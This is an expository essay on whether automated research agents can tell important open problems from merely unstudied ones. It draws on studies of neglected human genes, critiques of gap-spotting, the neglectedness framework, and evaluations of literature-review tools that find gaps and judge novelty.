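# Can automated research agents tell important open problems from merely unstudied ones?

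## Why a problem may have no papers, and what that says about its importance

A research agent is a system built on a language model that carries out steps of research, such as searching papers, proposing projects, running experiments and writing reports. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what such a system must be able to do, from finding the relevant literature to noticing that an experiment has failed and trying again with other settings. In the guide's worked example a person supplies the research question, but some newer systems choose their own. *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only the name of a field. It gathers the field's papers, datasets and code, chooses an idea, decides in advance what main result the paper must deliver, tests the idea in repeated rounds, and writes the paper once the measurements support it. In *AutoResearch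 at Production Scale* (2026), agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote, changed and ran training code across more than 220 experiments.

A system that picks its own questions needs some form of research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are known. An obvious place to start is a research gap, something the literature leaves unanswered, unresolved or untested. Gaps are plentiful and software can count them, but it is harder to judge whether a given gap is worth anyone's time. That judgment matters for plans to give AI systems some of the work of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend.

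### Five properties of a question

People often confuse five properties of a research question. A question is unstudied if no existing work has addressed it, whatever its worth. It is open if nobody knows the answer, whether or not people have worked on it. How life began, for example, is an open question with an enormous literature. Novelty is the degree to which a question or idea differs from existing work. A trial of a familiar drug on one more strain of mouse may be unstudied but hardly novel. A new approach to the origin of life would be novel despite all the earlier work on the question. Importance is how valuable an answer would be to knowledge or to people, regardless of how hard it is to get. Tractability is how likely a reasonable amount of work is to make progress.

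Presumably nobody has counted the commas on page 40 of every book in the Uppsala city library. That question is unstudied, open, fairly novel and tractable, but the answer would have no value.

Some people define importance to include tractability. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming said that a problem is important only if there is a reasonable attack on it. By that standard, time travel, teleportation and antigravity were not important problems, despite their vast potential consequences, because nobody knew how to start on them. This is sound advice for a scientist choosing what to work on, but it is an awkward definition, since a new instrument can make a problem important overnight without changing the value of its answer. Anyone interpreting an absence of papers also needs to separate tractability from the value of the answer. If a question has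 no papers because nobody knows how to attack it, the sensible response may be to wait or to build the missing tool, whereas if the answer is worthless, it is sensible to forget the question.

### Reasons for missing papers

Gaps in the literature often remain because nobody wanted them filled. The sociologist Howard Aldrich (2020), in *Don't Mind the Gap, Leap Over It!*, recalls a former fellow student's remark at a 1972 conference that some research fills "a much-needed gap in the literature". Researchers routinely pass over worthless questions and leave no published record of having done so.

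Difficulty can also leave a problem without papers, but not reliably. Famous hard problems attract hundreds of papers, including partial results, special cases and surveys of failed approaches. When a hard question has no papers at all, either the obstacle was obvious enough to put everybody off, or people tried and did not publish. A laboratory that spends a year on an idea and gets nothing usually has little to gain from writing it up. Someone working from the literature alone therefore can't distinguish a question that ten groups have failed to answer from one that nobody has tried, and an eleventh group may well start work believing it is the first.

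Sometimes a search misses existing papers because another discipline studied the question under a different name or because the index was incomplete. The result is a false gap, a question reported as unstudied although existing work answers it. Similar errors occur even in careful bibliometric work. Stoeger and Amaral (2022), in *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes*, built a database of when each human gene first appeared in the title or abstract of a paper. They then read 20 papers that the database had credited with introducing a new gene and found that three contained genes that earlier papers had already highlighted and their software had missed.

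Incentives can also keep people away from a question, whatever its answer is worth. In *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025) review earlier explanations of why biologists keep returning to the same few proteins. Scientists feel comfortable within their own expertise, funders and reviewers dislike areas with no supporting evidence, and promotion committees reward quick results, which come more easily with familiar methods and existing equipment. These pressures don't depend on what an unstudied protein does in the body.

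A question may also have become answerable only recently, through a new instrument, a new dataset or lower costs. In that case, the lack of papers reflects earlier conditions, and whoever notices first has an advantage. Or researchers may simply have overlooked the question. People who announce a gap usually have this explanation in mind, but it is the hardest to establish because it requires ruling out the others.

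A problem may have no papers for several of these reasons at once. If it is somewhat hard, badly funded and of middling value, no single reason fully explains the lack of papers.

### What a missing paper does to the odds

How far should the discovery that a question has no papers change one's opinion of its importance? Bayes' rule, the theorem on how evidence changes a probability, gives the answer. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

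*odds of importance, given no papers = odds of importance beforehand × (chance of no papers if important ÷ chance of no papers if unimportant)*

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A lack of papers is evidence against a problem's importance if the ratio is below 1, and evidence for it if the ratio is above 1.

The numbers in this example and the table are invented to show the logic. A field has 1,000 possible questions, of which 100 are important, so the odds that a given question is important are 1 to 9. Researchers in this field are fairly good at picking important questions, so only 20 of the important ones lack papers, compared with 720 of the unimportant ones. The likelihood ratio is 20% divided by 80%, or 0.25, which lowers the odds to 1 to 36 for a question without papers. Of the 740 unstudied questions, 20 are important, or 2.7%. Drawing at random from the whole field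 would turn up important questions almost four times as often. The table compares this field with two others of the same size.

| How researchers choose | Important questions without papers (of 100) | Unimportant questions without papers (of 900) | Likelihood ratio | Important share of the unstudied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They mostly pick important questions | 20 | 720 | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| They pick without regard to importance | 90 | 810 | 1 | 10% |
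| They tend to avoid important questions | 60 | 360 | 1.5 | 14.3% |

If a field has 1,000 questions, 10% of them important, and 90% of both the important and the unimportant ones have no papers, then 10% of the 900 unstudied questions are important. Knowing that a question is unstudied therefore doesn't help predict whether it is important, and the number of gaps in a field doesn't show what share of them matter. A lack of papers is evidence about importance only if important and unimportant questions go unstudied at different rates.

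Even in the field where researchers avoid important questions, only 14.3% of the gaps are important, and the other six out of seven are unimportant. Researchers may well avoid important questions because they are harder or slower to answer, in which case the gaps would contain more questions that are important but also more that are hopeless. An agent encouraged by the 14.3% would still have to find out why researchers had avoided a question.

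### Human genes as a test case

Knowing which of these fields a real science resembles requires a list of everything it could have studied, and few sciences have one. Human genetics comes close. Since the draft genome of 2001, biologists have had a nearly complete catalogue of human genes, including some 19,000 that code for proteins. It lists genes even if no one has studied them, so biologists can see which ones have been neglected.

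In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues combined 36 sources of data on genes. They trained a statistical model to predict how many papers a gene has from 430 physical, chemical and biological features, and tested it on genes it had not seen. For the 12,948 genes with complete data, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.64, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. A model using only 15 of the features was nearly as accurate. Those features include how abundant a gene's RNA and protein are, how long the gene is, and how strongly its protein repels water, all of which biologists had suspected of making a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods. They also include sensitivity to mutation, which is some indication of a gene's importance, so the model does not cleanly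 separate how easy a gene is to study from how important it is.

Adding data on how much biologists had published on the matching genes in other organisms improved the model's predictions considerably, raising the correlation to 0.87. Genes already reported by 1991 make up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature published in 2015.

Funding followed the same pattern. A gene's intrinsic features, together with the dates of the first reports on its counterparts in other species, predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health had spent on it, with a correlation of 0.70. Although the agency's focus is disease, adding 3,176 features on known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave a correlation of 0.43.

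Biologists do tend to study important genes more, but the difference in attention is far larger than the genes' apparent importance would justify. The most-studied genes received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied, but were only three to five times more likely to show signs of importance, either because people rarely carry a broken copy or because genome-wide studies had tied them to human traits.

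By Stoeger and colleagues' measure, 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full publication. For 83% of these genes, public databases already held data that could serve as a starting point for experiments, and for a quarter they held at least three kinds of such data. Many of these genes had therefore become practical to study, whatever had kept biologists away before. They estimated that studying every gene properly would take at least five decades at the current pace.

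Genes are neglected or studied for different reasons. C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and kept turning up in large-scale experiments, yet nobody followed it up until shortly before the 2018 study, when experiments showed that it helps keep the junctions between cells in the gut lining stable. The delay looks like the result of oversight or bad incentives. Most adult tissues contain no detectable RNA from TERT, and genes like that usually have few papers, but TERT became one of the most studied genes after biologists found that they could switch it on artificially. DICER1, which processes the small RNA molecules that regulate other genes, greatly surprised biologists because they had long paid little attention to regulation by anything except proteins.

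A later paper, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024), examined experiments that measure thousands of genes at once. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes changed significantly in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts of the resulting papers named only 161 of them. The 18,295 were about as well studied as human genes in general, and the 161 were much better studied, so the shift toward well-studied genes happened somewhere between the experiment and the write-up. An abstract has no room for thousands of names, and the researchers could not tell which step caused the shift. Still, of the gene studies, this one comes closest to measuring unreported results. An agent that reads mainly abstracts would miss the evidence on most of these genes, which is in data repositories.

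Richardson and colleagues then tested 45 proposed explanations for which genes are mentioned in an abstract, and 33 of them showed an association in at least one type of experiment. The best predictors were the number of existing papers on the gene and whether a standard catalogue sold a ready-made DNA construct for it. Fear of obscurity is a poor reason to avoid little-known genes, because papers on less-studied genes have generally been cited more than papers on popular ones since 2001. Among papers reporting the large-scale experiments themselves, how well studied the genes were made no clear difference to citations.

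They also report that a neglected gene led them to a discovery. An early version of their software for finding understudied genes drew their attention to *Sfpq*, which nobody had investigated in connection with ageing. Other researchers had shown that cells need it to copy long genes into RNA. This suggested that long genes in general might become less active with age, and data from several species supported this. They published in December 2022. Two other groups published the same finding within about three months, which suggests that the question had become answerable for everyone at around the same time.

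A more recent analysis gives more weight to difficulty. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, compared the 500 most-studied genes with samples from further down the ranking. Genes from the lower half tended to be evolutionarily younger, and natural selection had preserved their sequences less strictly. Their typical activity across tissues was about a quarter that of the top 500, and they were active in fewer tissues. A gene with no close relative in mice or flies, active in a single tissue, is harder to study. The sample left out genes with fewer than ten papers, so the findings describe little-studied genes, not wholly unstudied ones. Looser preservation is also ambiguous evidence, because it may mean that a gene matters less. New techniques have not removed the difficulty. *Protection of the human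 gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* notes that researchers can now in theory investigate any human gene, but that the work remains difficult, expensive and slow.

Real counts can replace some of the invented numbers in the odds calculation. Stoeger and Amaral found that by 2018, 14% of human genes had never been named in a title or abstract. The figure was 2.2% among the genes under the strongest evolutionary pressure, which are probably the most vital to health or fertility. If that pressure stands in for importance, learning that a gene has never appeared in a title or abstract cuts the chance that it belongs to this group to about a sixth of what it was. By the low bar of a single mention, human genetics resembles the field in which researchers mostly pick important questions. But the 2018 study's sharper criticism was about genes with some sign of importance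 and almost no follow-up.

Of 3,943 newly introduced genes that researchers could have taken up between 2010 and 2018, 42% never appeared in a title or abstract again in that period, and 22% appeared only once more. Forty of the genes, about 1%, accounted for 21% of all the pairings of a recent gene with a paper. Three of those 40, FTO (linked to obesity), C9orf72 (linked to dementia) and PALB2 (linked to cancer), are now better known than the great majority of human genes. Attention is an imperfect sign of value, but if value is similarly uneven, a set of research gaps that is 97% worthless could still be worth searching, provided the searcher has some way to identify the other 3%.

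The gene studies establish quite firmly that importance alone does not determine how much attention a gene gets. It is less certain how much of value lies among the ignored genes, since every measure of importance in these studies is indirect. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, a follow-up from the first year of the pandemic, found that research on the disease was passing over genes flagged by genome-wide data if few people had studied them before. But its authors said they could not yet assess how important any of the genes was.

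### The case against gap-spotting

In the case of DICER1, a search for gaps in the molecular biology of the time would probably have found many proteins that needed further study, but no sign that proteins were the wrong place to look. Alvesson and Sandberg (2011) make a similar argument about management research in *Generating Research Questions Through Problematization*. They call the usual method of finding questions "gap-spotting", in which researchers review the literature, identify or construct a gap, and offer to fill it. This method leaves the literature's assumptions in place. They argue that theories become influential largely by challenging assumptions, so a discipline that relies on gap-spotting will produce competent papers but few influential ideas.

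Alvesson and Sandberg show convincingly that researchers commonly justify their work by pointing to a gap in the literature. An earlier survey by Karen Locke and Karen Golden-Biddle found that 74 of 82 qualitative articles in two leading journals cited something incomplete or overlooked as their justification; the other eight argued that existing work was misleading. In Alvesson and Sandberg's sample of 52 articles from four journals, every one started from a gap. They also quote a journal editor's complaint that authors often point out a gap and forget to explain why filling it matters.

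Alvesson and Sandberg's explanation is partly about careers. Promotion and funding depend on regular publication, and an article that questions a field's assumptions may offend its reviewers. In a later article, they also blame professional norms and how researchers see themselves. The result is a taste for "well defined and neat (and as a consequence, sometimes trivial) research questions", in words that LSE's review *Constructing Research Questions* (2013) quotes from their book.

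The argument is stronger on researchers' habits than on the consequences of those habits. Articles show how researchers present their questions, which may not be how they found them, and an author may present a radical idea as a modest addition to get it past reviewers. Alvesson and Sandberg admit this, but reply that reviewers would probably notice the mismatch and that a challenge hidden from readers does little good anyway. They also grant that gap-spotting is crucial to building up a literature step by step, and that some gaps are large. Much of the evidence that challenging assumptions pays off concerns what makes a theory interesting, in one case to the board members of a journal, and an interesting theory can still be wrong. Despite these doubts, the argument holds as a point about method, because a list of gaps keeps to the boundaries set by existing papers and some valuable questions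 lie outside them.

### Neglect as a reason to work on something

Gap-spotting treats an empty spot in the literature as a reason to write a paper. Effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible with limited resources, has a more careful version of the same thought, meant for choosing which of the world's problems to work on. Dickens (2016), in *Evaluation frameworks, or when importance / neglectedness / tractability doesn't apply*, puts its three questions plainly: how big is the problem, how much work are people already doing on it, and can we make progress? The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has turned them into quantities that multiply together:

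*(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)*

The terms in the middle cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness is the last factor. One new researcher is a 10% increase in a field of ten people and a 0.1% increase in a field of a thousand, so the small field scores a hundred times higher on this factor. It keeps that advantage in the final result only if a given percentage increase in effort solves about as much of the problem in both fields. If the field is small because everyone who tries the problem fails, the middle factor shrinks and may eliminate the advantage. The rule therefore works best when the cause of the neglect is unrelated to the problem's value or difficulty, as with incentives or simple oversight.

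The main objection is that people count neglect more than once. Wiblin (2016), in *The important/neglected/tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, describes how people give a neglected problem a high score for neglectedness, another for importance because nobody has dealt with it, and a third for tractability because they assume the most promising approaches are still untried. *Against neglectedness* goes further and argues that neglect, as a rule of thumb applied in advance, is much weaker evidence than even a shallow look at the problem itself.

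The invented numbers from earlier make that plausible. In the most favourable field, 60 important and 360 unimportant questions lack papers. If an hour's reading lets a competent person keep 80% of the important ones while wrongly keeping 20% of the others, 48 important and 72 unimportant questions remain, and the important share rises from 14.3% to 40%. The hour of reading has a likelihood ratio of 4, compared with 1.5 for the missing papers. Whether a research agent can do the reading that well is an empirical question.

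Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* summarises a complaint by Dickens that people use the framework to choose particular interventions when it suits only the choice of broad areas. A single research project is much more like an intervention than a broad area. Without numbers, the framework's three questions also cannot rank two options if each does better on a different one, which will often be true of two research proposals.

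### Four yardsticks for an agent's choices

Testing whether an agent judges research questions well requires a standard to compare its choices with. Nobody can observe importance directly, so researchers have used four substitutes.

Expert ratings are the quickest to collect. Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025). Experts who rate only a written proposal cannot see how the work would have turned out, and they may share the assumptions that kept their field from studying the question.

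Carrying out the proposed work provides a result in place of an opinion. The result shows whether the idea succeeded, but not whether the success was worthwhile. Expense also limits such tests to cheap, quick projects.

A third method is to wait and see whether researchers take up the same question. This misses valuable questions that researchers keep ignoring, and it favours predictions that they will keep studying the same topics. In the 2018 gene study, for example, the number of papers on a gene up to 2010 correlated at 0.84 with the number in the following five years.

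Citations are the easiest sign of importance to count, which is one reason developers train models to predict them. But they reflect how much other authors noticed a paper, which depends on the field's size and fashions as well as the paper's worth. Stoeger and Amaral thought citations gave an incomplete picture, so they separately checked which papers on new genes were later cited by clinical trials.

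## How literature-review systems find research gaps

A system that chooses its own research question first needs candidates. Software finds them in the literature in four main ways, and what counts as a gap is different in each.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What counts as missing | Where importance enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting gap statements | Paragraphs or whole papers | Statements of what is unknown | Authors write that something is unknown, or their evidence stops short of a conclusion | Only in the authors' decision to raise the point |
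| Mapping keywords | Database records | Rare, outlying keywords | Few records use the term | Citations to papers that use the term |
| Linking literatures | Papers on separate topics | A pair of topics that may be connected | No paper discusses both topics | The user's choice of starting topic |
| Matching patterns and filtering | A few hundred papers | Written problem statements | No paper in the set resolves the pattern | Nowhere in the filter |

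### Gaps that authors state or imply

The most direct method is to collect statements where scientists admit not knowing something. *GAPMAP* (Salem, White and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models do this, mainly in biomedicine. It calls a gap explicit if the wording signals it, as in "remains unknown". An implicit gap is unstated, but a careful reader could infer it because a chain of claims lacks a link, a result may not hold beyond the conditions of the study, or two findings conflict. Suppose a compound improves a biomarker in mice, but that biomarker is a poor guide to how human patients fare. Then nobody knows whether the compound helps patients, even if no paper says so.

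The models looked for explicit gaps in 286 paragraphs from biodiversity assessments, which contained 657 labelled gap statements. The best model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, found 86% of them, and 81% of the statements it returned were correct. Papers on COVID-19 were harder because a surprising number, rather than a stock phrase, often signalled the gap. The best single model on these papers, OpenAI's GPT-5, reached 64%.

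To find implicit gaps, Salem and colleagues had models use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments. The model states a claim (the gap), the grounds (the passages that support it) and a warrant (one sentence explaining why the grounds lead to the claim). It then sorts its claims into more and less probable ones. The researchers took 212 paragraphs from 137 biomedical articles, hid the closing statements about future work, and asked the models to infer them. GPT-5 succeeded on 84% of the paragraphs and Google's small Gemma 2 model on 23%. Without worked examples in the prompt, even GPT-5 produced vague restatements.

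The scoring was lenient. A model could offer several claims and needed only one match, and a second language model decided what matched, with any probability above 0.4 counting. A deeper limitation is that the papers' authors had written down every gap before the researchers hid them. Success therefore shows that a model can predict what authors will call for next, but it is weaker evidence that the model would notice something they had missed.

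Salem and colleagues conclude that literature-review systems can identify "high-impact open questions", but they measured impact only in a small survey. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, inferred gaps from whole papers, and 18 of the papers' authors judged the results. Of these authors, 83% agreed that the gaps were factually correct. In 56% of responses, they fully agreed that the questions were still open, and in 26% they partly agreed. Among those who only partly agreed, 67% thought an answer might still advance the field significantly, though authors have an obvious reason to think well of questions in their own subject. The surveyed authors accepted 65% of the proposed follow-up projects and rejected the rest, mostly as infeasible.

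### Rare words on the edge of a map

A second approach looks for thinly covered areas and ignores what authors say about gaps. *Automated Identification of Research Gaps Using Keyword Clustering and an Embedding Model* (Frankowski, Wiśniewska and Matysik, 2026) describes software that takes a user's description of a problem and queries Scopus, a large commercial index of publications. The software ranks the publications by their similarity to the description, using an embedding model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It then extracts keywords from the top results and groups them into clusters.

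A keyword becomes a candidate gap if it meets four conditions:

- it occurs rarely;
- it lies farther out than 95% of the keywords in its cluster;
- it appears in highly cited works;
- it is not the name of a method.

This procedure produced eight candidates from 14,302 records on gamification in marketing, which is the use of game elements such as points and badges to sell things.

The distance condition always selects some terms, however thoroughly researchers have covered the subject. In a cluster of 200 keywords, about ten will lie beyond the 95th percentile. Requiring terms to be rare then narrows the list, but a rare term may just be an unusual name for something familiar.

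The citation condition is the method's only proxy for importance, and a weak one. A highly cited paper may use a rare keyword for an incidental detail of its sample, so its citations don't show that the keyword's topic is important. The condition also keeps the search close to work that is already popular, which excludes valuable questions in areas that nobody cites.

As validation, Frankowski and colleagues used five language models as annotators and report nearly twice as many "gap" classifications and a 24–30% rise in novelty scores. Terms chosen for being rare and peripheral ought to score well on novelty, and the results don't show whether marketing researchers would want to pursue any of the eight.

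### Is the emptiest region the most valuable?

A map of this kind can show how far a question lies from existing work. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2024; published in *Econometrica* in 2025) uses an economic model to test whether that distance measures the question's value. The model places all possible questions on an endless line. Their answers follow a Brownian path, the jagged track of a randomly drifting particle, so neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. Knowing one answer therefore helps a researcher guess those nearby, but the guesses get worse with distance. At a distance *d* beyond the last answered question, the variance of the guess (a measure of its uncertainty) is *d*. Between two answered questions that lie *X* apart, both known answers inform the guess, so the variance at a distance *d* from one of them is lower, at *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*.

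People act on a guess if its variance is no higher than *q*, the most they will tolerate. Acting is then worth 1 − variance/*q*. Otherwise, they do nothing and gain nothing. The value of knowledge is the sum of these gains over all questions.

Now suppose someone answers a question at distance *d* beyond the frontier. The territory past the new frontier is exactly as uncertain as the territory past the old one used to be, so the gain comes from the interval in between. Adding up 1 − *x*(*d* − *x*)/(*dq*) for every point *x* in that interval gives, for distances up to 4*q*:

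*gain = d − d²/(6q)*

The first term grows because a longer interval brings more questions within reach. The second term reduces the gain and grows faster, because guesses in the middle of a long interval are poor. The gain is largest at *d* = 3*q*. Beyond 4*q*, people stop guessing in the middle of the interval, and the formula has another term. The table applies the full formula. Its last column assumes, as the model does, that the cost of a given chance of success is proportional to the variance.

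| Distance beyond the frontier | Gain from the answer | Cost, compared with a question at distance *q* |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | 0.83*q* | 1 |
| 2*q* | 1.33*q* | 2 |
| 3*q* | 1.50*q* | 3 |
| 4*q* | 1.33*q* | 4 |
| 6*q* | 1.15*q* | 6 |
| Extremely far | Close to *q* | No upper limit |

Answering the most remote questions still yields about two-thirds of the maximum gain, because an isolated answer helps answer nearby questions. But these questions take far more effort, and once researchers account for that, they do best to stop short of 3*q*.

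Carnehl and Schneider assume that all questions are equally valuable in themselves, so their model leaves out trivial ones, such as how many commas a text contains. This assumption favors searching for gaps, yet even under it the emptiest region is not the best place to look. An agent can't use the model to find the best place, because distance in the model reflects how well one answer predicts another, whereas distance on a keyword map reflects how similarly people use words. The agent would also need the value of the model's parameter *q*, which nobody knows for a field like gamified marketing.

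Another argument for going farther out is that a distant discovery, or "moonshot", gives later researchers an interval to fill in. Carnehl and Schneider find that this can justify the immediate loss if society is patient and research costs are neither very low nor very high. *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* (Gans, 2026) removes the research costs and limits the model to two periods. In that version, an ideal planner never overshoots and then goes back to fill in the new interval. The case for moonshots therefore depends on research costs and on whether later researchers actually fill in the interval.

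### Linking separate literatures

Some gaps lie between two bodies of knowledge rather than beyond the frontier of one. In Carnehl and Schneider's model, an answer in such a gap can be worth more than any answer beyond the frontier. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.85*q* for an answer in the middle of a gap 6*q* wide, but only 0.33*q* if the gap is 2*q* wide, because people can already guess well across a narrow gap.

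In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a way to look for research gaps. One group of papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Another reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn cold and white when small blood vessels constrict, tended to have unusually viscous blood. The two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson combined the findings and proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found a benefit for patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

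Swanson's method became known as literature-based discovery. In its usual form, topic A has a known link to B, B has a known link to C, and no paper discusses A and C together. A user can supply both A and C and ask for the terms that connect them, or supply only C and have the software find possible A's through B. Swanson and the psychiatrist Neil Smalheiser later built a program, Arrowsmith, to help with the search.

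The absence of papers linking two topics is very weak evidence of an opportunity. A list of 10,000 topics has almost 50 million possible pairs, and most have never appeared in the same paper because the topics are unrelated. Requiring a connecting term rules out some of these pairs, though terms like "inflammation" connect nearly everything in medicine. Ranking pairs by the number or strength of their connections favours plausible links, which aren't necessarily useful. Swanson's link was useful because he started from a painful condition that lacked a good treatment, a safeguard that is lost when a research agent picks both topics itself.

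### Filtering candidates with a language model

*SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) combines a search for patterns with a language model's judgment. For each of five areas of machine learning, the system gathers 250 papers. A small model running on local hardware converts the papers into short statements of a fixed form, such as "method A assumes condition B" or "method A fails under condition C", each linked to a supporting passage. Ordinary code joins the statements into a graph and searches it for patterns that suggest a gap, such as several methods failing under the same condition or many papers reporting a limitation that none of them addresses.

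Such patterns can point to important problems. Gharat and Komiyama give a historical example from the theory of bandits, which studies how to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. A popular algorithm had a strong guarantee for payoffs within fixed limits, but researchers did not know how to extend it to payoffs that are occasionally enormous. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues later filled that gap.

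Most matches are less promising, so the model sorts them, under an instruction to be sceptical by default. It has four labels:

- "trivial", if the gap amounts to saying that a method can fail, with no named assumption or condition;
- "known_solved", if papers published after 2021 have largely dealt with it;
- "known_open", if experts know of the specific problem and have not solved it;
- "novel", if the pattern is not obvious and emerges only from reading several papers together.

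The system discards candidates with the first two labels and keeps the others. None of the labels depends on whether an answer would matter. Even "trivial" refers to how vague a question is, so a precisely worded question would not get that label even if its answer were worthless.

The surviving candidates go to five reviewers, all the same model with different instructions. For example, one looks for supporting evidence and another for signs that somebody has already solved the problem. They score evidence, novelty, feasibility, specificity and scope. Across the five areas, 39 gaps passed, and further rewriting and criticism reduced them to 15 finished problems. One of these is whether certain bandit methods that exploit a network structure can still learn when their environment changes abruptly. It is based on two papers about closely related methods. The write-up sets out notation, assumptions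 and a criterion for success, but includes little about how the answer would be used.

Five language models acting as judges gave the 15 problems an average score of 6.0 out of 10. Ideas from an earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, averaged 4.6 with the same small model and 5.8 with Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus. Even if these judges are reliable, their rubric covered only how well each problem was formulated. Gharat and Komiyama state that the scores do not establish novelty outside the chosen papers or future scientific impact.

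### Experts look at the proposed gaps

Human specialists have seldom assessed gaps that language models propose. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools available in July and August 2026 on 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind many severe storms in western Europe. The team knew the contents of this small literature completely, and Schultz had led a review of the same articles, published in 2025.

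Three tools received all 102 articles and had to write a synthesis on ten themes, the last being remaining research gaps. Google's NotebookLM repeated four gaps that authors had already stated. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also inferred gaps from what the articles lacked. For example, both proposed tracing the origin of the air across many events and comparing explanations of how the storms start. Their suggestions came close to the recommendations in the 2025 review, although all three tools also strayed into broader topics.

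This is encouraging, but the evidence is slight. Only two experts scored the answers, without knowing which tool wrote each one. Both were co-authors of the test, and one was Schultz, whose review served as the benchmark. Each tool answered only once. The prompt also gave the tools some help, since four of its ten themes reflected concerns from the 2025 review, including the disputed origin of the air. Schultz rated Claude's list of gaps highest and NotebookLM's lowest, while the other expert rated the three about equally and called NotebookLM's "fine, but quite uninsightful". Across the whole synthesis, their scores matched only 24% of the time. They rated writing, depth, accuracy, insight and usefulness to someone conducting a review, so even this test did not directly measure how much closing a gap would matter.

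### What the systems can search

The tools had all 102 articles when they proposed gaps. When Al Kalbani and colleagues had five tools search for those articles, the best found 42, the worst found 7, and all five together found 57. A system that infers gaps from its search results would have treated the other 45 articles as if they didn't exist.

Limited access explained much of the shortfall. After one of the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex went from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code from 15 to 79. The login gave the tools access to subscriptions and also got them past websites that had blocked them. For example, the American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its site blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles, while Codex, which wasn't blocked, found 8.

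Indexes also differ in how much of each article they search. Web of Science searches titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for "Spanish plume". Google Scholar searches full texts and returned 183. Some older articles are online only as scanned images, whose text can't be searched. Partly for these reasons, the five tools found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A question that scientists settled decades ago is therefore especially likely to look unstudied. These figures come from one topic and one run per tool, so the percentages may not carry over to other fields.

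Literature-review systems cannot always get usable text from every paper they select. In its run on reasoning in language models, SGHA got usable text from only 137 of the 250 papers it had selected, so it could not use the other 113 as evidence that somebody had already addressed a gap.

Reading errors can also hide real gaps. When the three tools classified all 102 articles, they recognised all 18 that discuss the Spanish plume in substance. But they also put between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions in that category, which makes the topic look more studied than it is. All three overstated how far the literature agreed, although the prompt told them not to claim a consensus without evidence. An agent that finds agreement where there is none will miss questions that are still open.

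Literature-review systems can also miss work published in languages other than English. Scopus and Web of Science cover English-language journals far better than others, and Scopus requires journals to provide titles and abstracts in English. Chinese researchers first published the structure of the malaria drug artemisinin in 1977, in Chinese. An English-only search the following year could easily have missed the paper, making the structure look unstudied.

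Ranking by citations favours large fields and older papers, which have had longer to collect citations. Al Kalbani and colleagues suggest that ease of access could also begin to affect citation rates as more authors cite what AI tools find for them. Papers behind a paywall or a bot filter would then look less important to any system that measures importance by citations.

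## How reliably systems tell whether a question has been studied

A research agent needs to check whether anyone has already answered a candidate question. If it wrongly reports that nobody has, a researcher may spend months on work that a reviewer then recognises as old. It can also make an unstudied question seem old, leading the researcher to drop a good project or a reviewer to undervalue the paper that answers it. The first error often comes to light eventually because somebody may know the earlier paper, but a wrongly abandoned project leaves no such evidence, especially if an automated filter discarded the idea before anyone saw it.

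### Old ideas labelled as new

The early evidence was mostly about false gaps. In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana.ai released the AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research from idea to paper. To decide whether an idea was new, it ran up to ten searches of the Semantic Scholar index and looked at up to ten results from each. If it found no clear match, it labelled the idea novel.

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave the AI Scientist two seed ideas on reducing the energy use of recommender systems, and it generated ten more. It labelled all twelve novel, including micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, an established technique for training models on small portions of data at a time. One of the seed ideas, e-fold cross-validation, had recently appeared under that name in several publications. Semantic Scholar listed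 them, but the AI Scientist's paper on e-fold cross-validation cited none of them.

This test was small, covering one topic and using a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. In earlier trials the system occasionally rejected an idea, and some of the twelve ideas may have been new to recommender systems even if the technique was already established in other fields. The e-fold case is a clearer error, because a search for the name would have found the papers.

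An old idea is harder to recognize when the wording has changed. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them to look for existing work that the documents resembled, rather than rate how original the ideas seemed, which requires no search. The experts found that 24% of the documents paraphrased earlier methods or borrowed heavily from them, and the researchers behind the earlier work confirmed the overlap. Including unconfirmed claims, the share was 36%.

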